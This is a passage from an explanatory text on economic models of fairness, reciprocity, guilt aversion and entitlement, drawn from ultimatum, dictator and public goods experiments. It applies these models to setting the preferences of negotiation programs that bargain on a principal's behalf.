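The threshold is the same share of any total, so at large stakes this formula has the same weakness as a fixed floor of 30%.

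Each unit the proposer adds to an offer below half costs him 1 and narrows the gap between their payoffs by 2, which is worth 2β to him. If β is above 1/2, he gains by giving more, so he offers half. He never offers more than half, because he would lose money and end up with less than the responder. If β is below 1/2, he prefers to keep as much as he can, and if he knew the responder's α, he would offer exactly the lowest amount she would accept.

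Proposers usually have to guess. Fehr and Schmidt suppose that α is 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for another 30%, 1 for another 30% and 4 for the remaining 10%. A proposer who knows these proportions and cares only about money need consider just four offers, because anything in between costs him more without winning over any more responders. If responders accept an offer exactly at their threshold, he can expect the following:

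| Offer out of 100 | Highest α among those who accept | Chance of acceptance | Expected take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 100 × 0.3 = 30 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 60% | 75 × 0.6 = 45 |
| 33.3 | 1 | 90% | 66.7 × 0.9 = 60 |
| 44.4 | 4 | 100% | 55.6 × 1 = 55.6 |

A proposer with no concern for the responder still offers a third. A proposer with a β of 0.25 offers 44.4, which is worth 52.8 to him, compared with 52.5 for offering a third.

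Fehr and Schmidt chose the proportions to fit what people do in ultimatum games. They set β to 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for another 30% and 0.6 for the remaining 40%, because about 40% of proposers offer an equal split and roughly 30% offer less than 40% of the money. The formula's success in the ultimatum game is therefore not evidence for it. A better test is whether the same proportions fit other games.

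Roth and colleagues ran a market game in four countries in which nine proposers each made an offer to a single responder, who could accept or reject the highest. Within about six rounds the responder was getting all the money. Fehr and Schmidt show that their formula predicts this whatever the players' α and β. A proposer who dislikes inequality cannot prevent it by bidding low, because somebody else will bid more, so he may as well try to win.

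In public goods games without punishment, 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round. But when Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing the contributions, about 80% contributed everything by the end. The formula can explain this too, because someone who contributed has less than someone who did not, and she will pay to close the gap if her α is high enough. The threat of punishment then makes even selfish players contribute. With Fehr and Schmidt's proportions, about 61% of randomly formed groups of four would include enough people willing to punish to sustain full cooperation. This calculation assumes that the people with the highest α also have the highest β, which Fehr and Schmidt admit is not fully realistic. How well anyone can measure these numbers or apply them from one game to another is a separate problem.

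The formula fails in the dictator game. It implies that dictators with a β above 1/2 give half and all others give nothing, yet most of the dictators in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt fix this by letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the gap. If a dictator's penalty is the square of the gap divided by 160, for example, she gives 30 out of 100. She keeps 70, and the penalty for the remaining gap of 40 is 10, so her utility is 60. Her utility would be 37.5 if she gave nothing and 50 if she gave half.

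Under this remedy, the same dictator tolerates a gap of 40 however much there is to divide, so she would give 480 out of 1,000. A designer could avoid this by measuring the gap as a share of the total, but would then have to decide which version better describes the principal's preferences.

### Comparing oneself with the average

*ERC* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000) assumes that each person's utility depends on her own payoff and on her share of the group's total. The letters stand for equity, reciprocity and competition. For a given payoff, she is happiest when her share is exactly 1/n in a group of n people. The paper doesn't specify the exact shape of the utility function.

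With two players, caring about your share of the total is close to disliking a gap between payoffs. The difference is easier to see with three. Suppose Anna gets 10, and the other two get either 10 each or 19 and 1. Her share is a third in both cases, so she is indifferent between them in Ockenfels and Bolton's model. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the second division lowers her utility by 9α/2 for being behind one player and by 9β/2 for being ahead of the other.

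Fehr and Schmidt criticise this model for two of its predictions. In the model, a very small departure from equality causes no discomfort, so a dictator who always wants more money will never give exactly half, although about a fifth of Forsythe and colleagues' dictators did. The model also predicts that a contributor with less than the average in the public goods game will be as willing to punish another contributor as to punish someone who gave nothing, because taking money from either raises her relative position. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the vast majority of punishments were imposed by contributors on non-contributors.

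### Helping people who already have more

In both models, someone who is behind would like the other person to have less. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, questioned whether this is true. They write the utility of a player B who faces a player A as a weighted average of the two payoffs:

- U_B = ρx_A + (1 − ρ)x_B when B has more than A;
- U_B = σx_A + (1 − σ)x_B when B has less.

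A third parameter lowers the weight on A's payoff when A has behaved badly, which brings in A's conduct as well as the payoffs.

Fehr and Schmidt's function is the special case in which ρ = β and σ = −α. With an α of 1, the player who had 40 out of 100 gets −1 × 60 + 2 × 40 = 20, the same as before. The disagreement about two-person games is therefore mainly about the sign of σ. When A has more than B, a negative σ means B wants to reduce A's payoff, and a positive σ means she is glad to see A gain and may give up a little of her own money to help. Charness and Rabin call the preference "social-welfare" when both weights are positive and ρ is at least as large as σ. People with this preference care about efficiency (the total that everyone receives) and care most about whoever has least. At one extreme, with ρ = 1 and σ = 0, B's utility is the lower of the two payoffs.

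People with such preferences never reject an ultimatum offer. Charness and Rabin argue that rejections are nonetheless poor evidence for inequality aversion. A responder who rejects a low offer both makes the payoffs more equal and punishes someone who has treated her badly, and she cannot do one without the other.

To separate these motives, they ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In the simplest ones, one player chose between two pairs of payoffs and the other had no say. The chooser's own payoff comes first in each pair:

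| First option | Second option | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 | 400 and 750 | 69% |
| 400 and 400 | 375 and 750 | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| 600 and 300 | 500 and 700 | 33% |
| 700 and 200 | 600 and 600 | 73% |
| 800 and 0 | 400 and 400 | 22% |
| 200 and 800 | 0 and 0 | 0% |

About half of the players gave up 25 so that someone else could have 350 more, although this left them far behind. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain that choice with any permitted value of α, because the chooser loses money and also suffers from the gap. But falling behind made people less generous. In two of the games, a player could give up 100 to give the other 400 more. About three-quarters did so when it made their payoffs equal, but only a third did when it put the other player ahead.

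The last row of the table has the same payoffs as an ultimatum offer of 20%, but no proposer made the offer. Fehr and Schmidt's proportions imply that 70% of people would prefer that both players get 0, yet none of the 36 choosers did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 9% and 12% of Charness and Rabin's players rejected the same 20% even in games where another player had passed up an equal split to offer it.

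Social-welfare preferences were consistent with 97% of the choices in the two-person dictator games, against 75% for inequality aversion and 68% for pure self-interest. Many of these choices could fit either theory, so a fairer comparison counts only the cases in which a theory allowed a single answer. In those cases, social-welfare preferences were right 54 times out of 62 and inequality aversion 49 times out of 106. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that these percentages depend on which games the experimenters include. They also estimated the weights and found that someone who is ahead cares a great deal about the other player's payoff, while someone who is behind hardly cares at all (σ is close to zero) if the other has done her no wrong.

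### Three-person divisions

Experiments with three people can test the theories against each other more directly. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) gives an example of what such a test needs. One person chooses how much she and two others receive. If she can have 8 while the others get 9 and 4, or 8 while they get 8 each, she may choose the equal split because she dislikes inequality. But the equal split also gives the group a larger total and helps the poorest, so we can learn little about her motive from her choice. If she also has a third option, in which she gets 10 and the others get 11 and 9, everyone is better off under that option, and she would choose the equal split over it only if she disliked inequality for its own sake.

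Engelmann and Strobel ran several games of this kind with first-year economics students in Berlin. In the two below, the person in the middle decided how much a richer and a poorer person would get. Her own payoff was the same whatever she chose, so selfishness could not affect the result. The amounts are in German marks.

| Game | Richest, middle, poorest | Total | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8.2, 5.6, 4.6 | 18.4 | 84% |
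| F | 8.8, 5.6, 3.6 | 18.0 | 10% |
| F | 9.4, 5.6, 2.6 | 17.6 | 6% |
| E | 9.4, 6.4, 2.6 | 18.4 | 40% |
| E | 8.4, 6.4, 3.2 | 18.0 | 24% |
| E | 7.4, 6.4, 3.8 | 17.6 | 37% |

Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives the highest utility to the division in which the other two payoffs are closest to the middle one, which is the first division in game F and the last in game E. Ockenfels and Bolton's model predicts the opposite choice in each game, because it depends only on how the middle payoff compares with the average.

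Across the two games, 60% of the students chose the division that Fehr and Schmidt's formula favours, and 23% chose the one that Ockenfels and Bolton's favours. But their choices also depended heavily on the total payoff. Students chose Fehr and Schmidt's division 84% of the time when it had the largest total and only 37% of the time when it had the smallest. That division also gives the most to the poorest person in both games, so students may have chosen it to help the poorest rather than because they dislike inequality.

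Another set of games separated these two motives. The person with the middle payoff could lower the poorest person's payoff, which also lowered the richest person's and brought it closer to her own. Fehr and Schmidt's formula favours doing this, but 70% of the students chose the division that was best for both of the others. In one version, that division cost the chooser two marks, or 22% of the most she could have had, and 77% still chose it. A selfish chooser and an inequality-averse one would both have picked the same other division, which only one student in six chose. Each group had only about 30 students, and Engelmann and Strobel note that a curved version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula could account for some of the choices.

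Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that the result depended on who the students were. Economics and business students learn early that efficiency is desirable, and people from other fields had a much weaker preference for it. They also found that women were more egalitarian than men, but that political attitudes made no difference to whether people put equality before efficiency. If this is right, the Berlin results show that a formula fitted to one group of people can be wrong for another, but they do not refute inequality aversion in general. An agent that negotiates for a nurse, for example, should not use weights estimated from economics students.

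### Whether givers are consistent

These disputes are about which function is right, but a more basic question is whether people's giving is orderly enough for any function to describe it. The best evidence that it is comes from an experiment James Andreoni and John Miller published in 2002. Each dictator made a series of choices in which the price of giving varied, so that a unit the dictator gave up was sometimes worth more to the recipient than to the dictator, and sometimes less.

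Varying the price of giving can expose contradictions in a dictator's choices. In an invented example, a dictator has 100 and gives away 50, with each unit worth the same to both players. She could have kept 74 and given the other player 18, with 8 left over, so she apparently prefers 50 each to that. Next she has 80, and the experimenter triples whatever she gives. She gives 6, which leaves her with 74 and the other player with 18. By giving 30, she could have kept 50 and left the other player 90, which is the same for her as the even split and better for the other player. No utility function that rises with both payoffs can describe both choices.

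Andreoni and Miller found that most people did not contradict themselves in this way. These people's choices were consistent with a well-behaved utility function, as if they were buying two goods, money for themselves and money for someone else, and adjusting to the prices. The strongest argument for trying to write a principal's generosity into a formula is this evidence that generous behaviour can be as systematic as shopping.

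The finding does not support Fehr and Schmidt's function in particular. Charness and Rabin point out that many of Andreoni and Miller's dictators gave money to people who were already getting more than they were, the opposite of what inequality aversion predicts. Because the recipients were passive, the experiment also could not test whether people remain as consistent when reacting to how someone has treated them.

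### What a delegate would do with such a function

Suppose a designer gives a program Fehr and Schmidt's function with an α of 0.75 and a β of 0.25. As responder, the program refuses 20 out of 100, because accepting is worth 20 − 0.75 × 60 = −25 and refusing is worth 0. The designer no longer has to enter a false reservation value of 30 to get this refusal. The function also improves the program's behaviour as proposer. If, as guessed earlier, an offer of 40 is accepted with probability 0.95 and an offer of 20 with probability 0.6, then offering 40 is worth 0.95 × (60 − 0.25 × 20) = 52.3 and offering 20 is worth 0.6 × (80 − 0.25 × 60) = 39. The program therefore offers 40, whereas the one with the false reservation value offered 20.

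As dictator, this program keeps all 100. Raising β to 0.6 makes it give half, and only a curved penalty would make it give 30. If the designer instead uses social-welfare weights, such as a ρ of 0.6 and a σ of 0.1, the program also gives half as dictator but accepts any offer, even 0. A principal who tested only the dictator role would see the same behavior from both versions and would not find out that the second can never refuse an insulting offer.

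Calculating any of these functions requires knowing what the other side gets. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, players could work this out because they all knew how everyone's choices would turn into money. But in the negotiation competition described earlier, each program's utility function is private, and in ordinary trade a seller seldom reveals her costs.

The desk buyer's weights imply that delivery in 2 days rather than 10 is worth about 53 to her. Suppose that paying 200 and waiting 10 days would be no better for her than having no deal, and that her program has a β of 0.6, so it aims to equalise the two sides' gains. She would then pay up to about 253 for delivery in 2 days. Delivering that early costs the seller 16 on top of what she paid for the desk. If the program estimates that the seller paid 60, it calculates her total cost as 76 and agrees to a price of about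 165, halfway between 76 and 253. If it estimates that she paid 100, it calculates her total cost as 116 and agrees to about 185. The seller therefore earns 20 more by exaggerating her costs by 40. This lie would have gained her nothing with the original program, which ignored her costs.

The designer must also decide whom the principal compares herself with. Fehr and Schmidt assume that players in a laboratory compare themselves with the other players and regard an equal split as fair, because the players arrive as strangers and get their roles by chance. Fehr and Schmidt think the right comparison outside the laboratory has to be determined case by case. They cite research by Truman Bewley, which found that workers at firms without unions compared their pay only with that of others in the same firm. They also cite a study by Linda Babcock and colleagues, which found that wages in other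 school districts strongly affected bargaining between teachers' unions and school boards. People may also feel differently about inequality when dealing with a friend than when doing business with a stranger.

Whom the principal compares herself with can change whether her program should accept an offer. Suppose a seller offers her 30 out of 100, and her α is 1. If she compares herself only with the seller, accepting is worth 30 − 40 = −10 and refusing is worth 0, so the program should refuse. If she also compares herself with a neighbour who has already accepted 30 from a similar seller, the formula averages the two comparisons, and accepting is worth 30 − ½ × 40 = 10. Refusing would leave her level with the seller but 30 behind the neighbour, which is worth 0 − ½ × 30 = −15. The program should now accept the same offer, with the same α.

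## Intentions and beliefs

As Charness and Rabin pointed out, a responder who rejects a low offer may be reacting to the split or to the proposer who chose it. Experimenters can separate the two motives by limiting what the proposer can offer.

### The same offer with different alternatives

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) gave proposers 10 points and only two ways to split them. One split was always 8–2 in the proposer's favor, and the other differed across four games. For each game, responders said in advance whether they would accept each split.

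| Proposer's other option | Responders who rejected 8–2 | Rating of 8–2 in a questionnaire with similar options |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% | −70.6 |
| 2–8 | 27% | −47.7 |
| None (both options were 8–2) | 18% | −31.5 |
| 10–0 | 9% | −9.1 |

The ratings come from *A theory of reciprocity* (2006), for which Falk and Fischbacher asked 111 students in Zurich how kind they would find various divisions of 10 francs, on a scale from −100 to +100. For the two middle rows, the options were the same as in the games. The proposer could also have chosen 2–8 in the first row and 9–1 in the last. No money was at stake, but the ratings fall in the same order as the rejections.

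The second row is perhaps the most surprising. A proposer who kept 8 when he could have given 8 away passed up a more generous offer, yet responders accepted his offer more often than that of a proposer who passed up an equal split. Falk and Fischbacher's explanation is that people think it unreasonable to expect someone to put himself at a disadvantage. A proposer who did give away 8 in this situation was rated 61.9, almost the same as the 62.0 he received when he could choose any split.

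No utility function u(own, other) that depends only on the two payoffs can produce these rejection rates. In all four games, a responder facing 8–2 gets u(2, 8) if she accepts and u(0, 0) if she rejects, and neither number depends on the split the proposer passed over. If u(2, 8) is larger, she accepts in all four games, and if u(0, 0) is larger, she rejects in all four. Responders may have different functions, but unless some are exactly indifferent, each makes the same choice in all four games, so the share who reject must be the same in each. Allowing for mistakes doesn't change this, because a responder who errs more often when the two utilities are close is equally likely to err in each game.

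The argument assumes nothing about the shape of u, so it covers inequality aversion with any α and β, Ockenfels and Bolton's model, and Charness and Rabin's model without its parameter for bad conduct. Chance could still account for some of the variation in a small experiment, but later data show a difference in the same direction. Among 427 Hamburg students in an online experiment, 36% rejected an 8–2 split when the proposer had no alternative, and 57% rejected it when he could have offered 5–5. The experimenters paid only about a tenth of these responders.

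The results also matter for a program that makes offers. If responders nearly always accept 5–5, a proposer choosing between 5–5 and 8–2 earns on average about 5 from the first and 8 × 0.56 = 4.5 from the second. When the alternative is 10–0, the same 8–2 offer earns 8 × 0.91 = 7.3 on average. A program that estimates the chance of acceptance from the offer alone will misjudge that chance in at least one of these games.

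### Offers that nobody chose

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount (1995) had a random device select the offers instead of the proposer. According to Falk and Fischbacher, responders accepted a given offer much more often when the device had selected it than when a proposer had, but some still rejected very unequal offers. Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak (2023), in *When Fairness Matters*, also compared chosen offers with offers assigned by lottery, without deceiving participants about which was which. Participants were more likely to reject unequal offers whether the offers were chosen or assigned.

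Rewards weaken in the same way. In Gary Charness's experiment, high wages led to less extra effort from workers when a third party or a random mechanism set them than when the employer did. So intentions and outcomes both matter, and a theory based on only one of them is incomplete.

### A utility function that includes kindness

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from the idea that people like to help those who are helping them and hurt those who are hurting them. He writes player A's utility as

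U_A = A's payoff + k_B × (1 + k_A),

where k_A is how kind A is to B and k_B is how kind A thinks B is to her. If k_B is positive, A gains by being kind, and if it is negative, she gains by being unkind. The 1 has no effect on her choice, because she cannot change k_B.

To calculate k_A, start with what A believes B will do. Each of A's options then gives B a certain payoff. B's fair payoff is halfway between the highest and the lowest of these, leaving out of the average any option that is worse for one player and no better for the other. Kindness is

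k_A = (what B gets − B's fair payoff) ÷ (the most B could get − the least B could get).

k_A is 0 if A cannot affect B's payoff. k_B is calculated the same way with the players exchanged, except that the calculation starts with what A thinks B expects her to do. A's utility therefore depends on her belief about B's belief. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced games of this type in 1989, calling them psychological games.

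Suppose two negotiators each decide at the same time whether to be soft or tough. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B is soft | B is tough |
|---|---|---|
| A is soft | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
| A is tough | 0.6, 0 | −0.2, −0.2 |

If both players care only about money, each wants to make the opposite choice, tough or soft, from the other. In the only equilibria where neither player randomises, one is tough and the other is soft.

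Suppose both players have Rabin's utility function, and A thinks that B will be soft and that B expects A to be soft too. A can leave B with 0.4 or 0, so B's fair payoff is 0.2. A's kindness is (0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 if she is soft and −0.5 if she is tough. By the same calculation, B's kindness in being soft is 0.5. A's utility is therefore 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.15 if she is soft and 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85 if she is tough. She gives up 0.2 to return B's kindness, and since B reasons in the same way, both are soft.

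Suppose instead that A thinks B will be tough and that B expects her to be tough. If A is soft, she gets 0 and B gets 0.6. If she is tough, both get −0.2. Being tough is worse for both players, so the fair payoff for B is based only on A being soft, which makes it 0.6. The kindness of being soft is therefore 0, and the kindness of being tough is (−0.2 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = −1. B's toughness also has a kindness of −1. A's utility is 0 − 1 × (1 + 0) = −1 if she is soft and −0.2 − 1 × (1 − 1) = −0.2 if she is tough. She therefore gives up 0.2 to hurt B, and B does the same to her.

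The same two people, with the same preferences and options, can end up with 0.4 each or −0.2 each. In both cases their beliefs are correct and neither wants to change her choice. If B had expected A to be soft, her toughness would have been less hostile, with a kindness of −0.5 instead of −1, because she would have been taking money for herself rather than losing money to spite A.

Both equilibria disappear when more is at stake. If every payoff is ten times as large, A's utility against a soft partner is 4.75 from being soft and 6.25 from being tough. Against a tough partner, it is −1 from being soft and −2 from being tough. Kindness always lies between −1 and 0.5, so large sums of money outweigh it. This agrees with the finding that responders reject fewer offers as the stakes rise, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not predict. But Rabin's formula doesn't specify how much money one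 unit of kindness is worth, so a designer also has to decide that.

### Kindness when players move in turn

Rabin's model covers games in which players choose at the same time. If players move in turn and the utility function uses only the beliefs they had at the start, the model can give absurd results. For example, a player who expected her partner to cooperate would still treat him as kind after watching him defect.

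In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's 2004 theory, a player recalculates the other's kindness at each of her decisions, using what has happened so far. They proved that an equilibrium always exists in the class of games they study, and applied the theory to the ultimatum game and to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. When other researchers later asked players in a similar pair of games about their beliefs, second movers mostly chose as the theory predicts, but about a fifth of first movers were kinder than either self-interest or the theory would predict.

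The theory does worse on the four games with an 8–2 offer. In these games, the kindness of an offer is the offer minus the midpoint between the most and the least the proposer could have offered. When the other option is 5–5, the midpoint is 3.5 and an offer of 2 has a kindness of −1.5. When the other option is 2–8, the midpoint is 5 and the kindness is −3, so the theory predicts more rejections than in the 5–5 game, but there were fewer. With no alternative, or with 10–0 as the alternative, the kindness is 0 or +1 and the theory predicts no rejections, but 18% and 9% of responders rejected the offer.

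Falk and Fischbacher's model combines intentions with inequality. It multiplies the gap between the payoffs, which is −6 for the responder in all four games, by an intention factor. The factor is 1 if the proposer passed up a better offer that he could reasonably have made. Otherwise, it is a number ε between 0 and 1, which measures how much the responder cares about the outcome regardless of intention. The model correctly predicts the most rejections when the alternative is 5–5. It also predicts equal rejection rates in the other three games, but the actual rates ranged from 27% to 9%.

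In Falk and Fischbacher's version of the ultimatum game, the unkindness of an offer also depends on whether the proposer expected to get away with it. Say he offers a share c below half and expects the responder to accept with probability p. On average he intends to finish p(1 − 2c) ahead of her. By rejecting, she takes 1 − c from him and loses c herself, so she rejects if

ρ × p(1 − 2c) × (1 − c) > c,

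where ρ is the strength of her desire to reciprocate. With ρ = 2 and an offer of 0.2, the left side is 0.96p. She rejects if p is above roughly 0.21 and accepts if it is below. In equilibrium the proposer's expectation has to be correct, so she accepts 21% of the time. If a random device makes the offer and her ε is 0.2, the left side is at most 0.192, and she always accepts. This is the pattern that Blount found.

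In the Hamburg experiment, each student answered twelve small ultimatum games that all included an 8–2 offer. Falk and Fischbacher's theory fit every answer to that offer for 220 of the 427 students. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory did so for 114, although the test excluded some equilibria that their theory allows. Both theories fit the answers less well when the proposer had four options instead of two. In three of the four-option games, the proposer could have offered 5–5, so Falk and Fischbacher's factor was 1 in all three, but the rejection rate for 8–2 ranged from 50% to 62% depending on the other two options.

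Economists also disagree about how players should update their beliefs. Jiang and Wu (2019) argue that people don't always judge kindness by their latest beliefs, and show that a different rule can change the predicted equilibrium. *Reciprocity and Dynamic Consistency* (Battigalli and Manzoni, 2026) proposes a theory that is dynamically consistent, unlike Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's, meaning that a player who has made a plan still wants to follow it when the time comes. Dynamic consistency would matter to a principal who approves a program's plan in advance, because a program whose preferences shift as it updates its beliefs may later depart from that plan.

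### Not wanting to disappoint

Beliefs can also enter through guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than one thinks they expect. A simple version of the utility function is

U = own payoff − g × max(what the other expects − what she gets, 0).

If g is 1.5, each unit a dictator gives costs her 1 and spares her 1.5 in guilt, until she has given what she thinks the recipient expects. She gives 30 out of 100 if she thinks he expects 30, and 10 if she thinks he expects 10. If g is below 1, she gives nothing.

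Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested this idea in an experiment published in 2006. Player A could take $5 and leave B with $5, or trust B to decide. B could then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. When B could send A a message beforehand, the share of Bs who chose the generous option rose from 44% to 67%. Bs who thought A expected more of them were also more likely to be generous, as guilt aversion predicts.

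This correlation may also arise because generous people assume that others expect the generosity they would expect themselves. To test this, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues asked the first players in a 2010 study what they expected and told the second players the answers. The answers had almost no relation to how much the second players gave. In 2008, Christoph Vanberg had already questioned the role of promises by giving some players a new partner, to whom someone else had made a promise. The new partners expected about as much as the old ones, but players were less generous to them than to partners to whom they had made a promise themselves. Apparently, players cared more about keeping their word than about not disappointing their partner.

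Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner offered a partial defence in 2015. In their experiment, some dictators gave more when recipients expected more, but others gave less, perhaps because they enjoyed exceeding expectations and found this easier when expectations were low. These opposite effects can cancel out in an average. A designer would still have to find out which group the principal belongs to before using the formula, because the sign of the effect differs between the groups.

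### What these functions require of a delegate

To apply Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the program buying a desk has to estimate the seller's profit on the deal she offers. To judge her kindness, it also has to know which other deals she could have offered. If she says that 160 is the lowest price she can accept, the program cannot easily check whether that is true.

The designer must also decide which options count, because an ordinary negotiation has no experimenter to list them. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure, if every split from 0 to 100 was possible, an offer of 20 out of 100 is 30 below the midpoint of 50. If the program assumes that nobody would offer more than 50, the midpoint falls to 25 and the same offer is only 5 below it.

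Beliefs about beliefs are even harder to estimate. In Falk and Fischbacher's formula, a low offer is more unkind if the proposer expected the program to accept it. A program known for accepting anything should therefore rate a low offer as more unkind than a program known for being strict. A guilt-averse program has the opposite weakness, because the other side can get more from it by claiming to expect more.

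Even all this information would not determine which equilibrium a program should play. If two copies of the same program play the soft-or-tough game, they earn 0.4 each or lose 0.2 each, depending on their initial beliefs. The designer has to supply those beliefs, and they may affect the principal's earnings more than the exact value of any parameter.

A cruder rule would avoid many of these problems because the program would not have to guess what anyone believes. The principal could set one acceptance threshold for cases where the program can verify that the other side passed up a fairer deal, and a lower one for all other cases. This would capture the largest difference in Falk and colleagues' results, between a proposer who could have offered 5–5 and one who could not. The program would still make some mistakes.

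### When the other side is also a program

Falk and Fischbacher say an action reveals an intention only if the actor could have chosen something fairer or less fair and had full control over the choice. Programs meet these conditions to different degrees. The freight broker's program described earlier calculates each offer from the time left and two price limits. It has no alternatives when it makes an offer, so by the first condition the offer reveals no more about intention than one drawn at random.

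But somebody chose the price limits and the shape of the curve. If a broker sets her program to start at a very low price, she has made much the same choice as a proposer who makes a low offer in person, only earlier. It seems more reasonable to judge her by the settings she could have chosen than by the bids the program could have sent. If she bought the program ready-made and never opened the settings, she had only partial control. Falk and Fischbacher's basic intention factor can't represent partial control, because it is either 1 or ε.

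Other programs compare many possible bids and estimate how likely the opponent is to accept each one. A designer could put these bids and estimates into a kindness function in place of a proposer's options and beliefs. The calculation would work, but it is doubtful that the result would measure kindness. *Perfect Sequential Reciprocity and Dynamic Consistency* defines kindness by the consequences a person expects her behaviour to have. The program's owner, who loses money if the opponent refuses, may never have seen the bids or the estimates.

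## Norms, entitlement and wording

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter handed out the money and half was the obvious fair share. What people consider fair changes when someone has worked for the money, when they can take as well as give, or when the instructions are worded differently. None of these changes has to involve anyone's intentions, so a program that judges kindness correctly can still be wrong about what people consider fair.

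### When taking is allowed

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) let some dictators take money as well as give it. Each player received $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the basic version, the dictator could give the other player any part of the extra $5, in steps of 50 cents. A second group of dictators could either do this or take $1 from the other player, and two more groups could take up to $5.

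| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could also take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The option to take $1 halved the proportion of givers. Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't explain the drop, because a dictator with a β above 1/2 gives $2.50, leaving both players with $7.50, whether or not she can take money. A curved penalty doesn't explain it either, because someone who would rather give $1 than nothing should like taking $1 even less than giving nothing. Nicholas Bardsley found a similar effect in an experiment published in 2008, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

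List suggests that the option to take money changes the social norm. In the basic game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice, but it looks moderate to a dictator who could have taken money. List acknowledges that his experiment cannot identify the exact cause. Dictators may also have thought that the other player's money was really theirs because the experimenter let them take it.

### Avoiding free information

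Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave dictators another kind of excuse in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). Dictators chose between option A, which paid them $6 and the other player $1, and option B, which paid both players $5. About 74% chose B. In a second version, the dictator's payoffs stayed the same, but chance decided whether the other player got $1 from A and $5 from B, or $5 from A and $1 from B. The dictator could click a button to find out which, at no cost.

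According to *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), 44% of dictators chose without clicking to find out whether the two players' interests conflicted. When those interests did conflict, only 37% of dictators chose B, half as many as in the first version.

A dictator who cares about the other player's payoff should click. Suppose she counts each dollar for him as half a dollar for herself. If she knows that their interests conflict, B is worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 to her and A is worth 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, so she chooses B. If she doesn't click, her best choice is A, which is worth 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 because it gives him $3 on average. If she clicks, she can choose B when their interests conflict and A when they don't, which is worth (7.5 + 8.5) ÷ 2 = 8 on average. The same reasoning applies to anyone who would knowingly give up the dollar. Among fully informed dictators, 26% kept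 the dollar, so at least 18% of dictators seem to have passed up free information that they would have acted on.

But clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed this difference by having dictators open one of two folders, only one of which showed the other player's payoffs. Nobody could link a choice to a person. The share who chose B fell from 78% with full information to 22% with the folders, though only 54 people took part, including the recipients. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies of this game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45%, stayed ignorant.

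The proportion of participants who did not learn the payoffs ranged from 16% to 73% in single studies. Grossman and Hua report that it falls sharply when participants see the payoffs unless they ask not to. Some of the ignorance may also be due to inattention.

A program that maximises expected utility always looks up free information that could change its decision. If it finds that a deal would hurt the seller, it may pay him more than the principal would have paid if she had bargained herself without asking how the deal would affect him. The program's designer therefore needs to know whether the principal wants it to be as generous as she would be with full information, or as generous as she usually is.

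### Money that people have earned

In *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002), dictators divided money they had earned. When they were also completely anonymous, 95% kept all of it. In earlier games with complete anonymity but unearned money, about 40% of dictators shared some.

In the last of List's four versions, both players spent half an hour preparing letters for a charity, earning the dictator $10 and the other player $5. Hardly any dictators gave, 66% neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything. When the money was unearned, at least half of the dictators had taken $4 or more. People who have earned their money are less willing to share it, but also less willing to take what someone else has earned. A designer cannot reproduce both effects by adjusting the weight on the other player's payoff. A lower weight would explain why Cherry and colleagues'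 dictators shared so little, but would make List's dictators take more.

These players seem to think that people are entitled to what they earn, but they may disagree about what counts as earning it. In a 2007 experiment, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, had players produce the money before dividing it. Each player chose how much to invest, and the experimenters set the rate of return, so what she produced depended partly on her choice and partly on luck. The researchers considered three ideals:

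- Strict egalitarians think that everyone should get an equal share.
- Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, so they divide the money in proportion to what each person put in.
- Libertarians think that each person should keep what she produced.

Cappelen and colleagues estimated how common each fairness ideal was and, separately, how much weight people gave to fairness. Two people may be equally willing to give up money for a fair result but disagree about which result is fair.

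### Dividing 100 among unequal workers

Suppose Ruth and Tom earn 100 together. Ruth works eight hours and Tom two, so dividing the money by effort gives Ruth 80 and Tom 20. By luck, Tom has the better machine and makes 20 an hour, while Ruth makes 7.50, so dividing it by output gives Ruth 60 and Tom 40. If their machines were equally good, the two divisions would be the same.

One of them now proposes a split, and the other's program decides whether to accept it. The program scores an offer as the payoff minus 1.5 times any shortfall from the fair share, and scores refusal as 0. If the fair share is f, the program accepts an offer x when x ≥ 1.5 × (f − x), which means x ≥ 0.6f.

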